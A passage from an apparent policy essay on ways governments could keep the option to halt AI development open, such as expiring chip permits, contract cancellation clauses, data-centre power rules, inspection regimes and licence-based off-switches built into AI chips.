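A permit could also expire with each set of chips. The owner would then need permission to install the next set, so people could reconsider about every five years. If new chips count as upgrades, the Sanders bill comes close to this while its moratorium lasts, but it doesn't provide for regular reviews afterwards.

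Some construction contracts let the client cancel between stages. These clauses protect the client's money, and companies don't have to use them when a project endangers other people. Governments could require similar clauses as a condition of a permit and agree on compensation in advance. Companies and voters would then know how much the government would have to pay if it later stopped the project. The sum would have to be modest, or governments would be reluctant to use the clause.

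### Power that other people can use

Power supply rules meant to protect households can make data centres harder to undo. In February 2026 Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which would require data centres to have their own source of power. A power plant with no connection to the grid would be harder to reuse than a connected one, because its owner would have nobody else to sell to when the data centre closed.

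Food & Water Watch doubts that separate power would fully protect households. When a power plant leaves the grid to serve a data centre, other customers may have to pay for the lines it used. The group cites an estimate by the utility Exelon that exempting one 480-megawatt customer from grid charges would cost households $121 million a year, or about $26 each. But other customers can also end up paying for lines when a data centre connected to the grid closes. A contract that made the data centre's owner keep paying for the lines after closure would reduce that risk without taking the power plant off the grid.

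Congress is closer to agreeing on electricity costs than on a moratorium. The House has overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). The Senate blocked a bill that would have made technology companies pay for the power plants and other infrastructure they need, though Trump had promised to sign it. Laws like these would not slow AI or make data centres easier to close. They might help construction by removing one of the most common reasons for opposing it.

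### Preparing to stop without stopping

Governments could also develop the means to halt AI before deciding whether to use them, which could keep that choice open at a modest cost.

The Sanders bill would let officials inspect data centres and demand information, but mainly to enforce the moratorium and its reporting rules. An agreement on AI would need inspectors to tell training from ordinary use without learning too many commercial secrets. Barnett warns that developers might find ways to deceive such monitoring. Even if nobody did, suspicion could make countries distrust the monitoring, and they might then demand full access to one another's work.

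Another possibility is to build an off switch into each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that stops working without a valid licence. To get a licence, the chip generates a random number and sends it to an authority, which signs the number with a secret key. The chip then checks the signature using a matching public key built into its circuits. Because the number is new each time, an old licence will almost certainly not work again.

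Chips with a built-in off switch could run normally for years if nothing went wrong, so the switch would preserve the option to stop with little disruption to their owners. But it would have to be built into new chips at the factory, and could not shut down those already in use. Whoever held the secret key could also shut down hospitals and businesses that relied on the chips. If keys from several governments were required, no government could turn the chips back on alone, but any one of them could turn the chips off.
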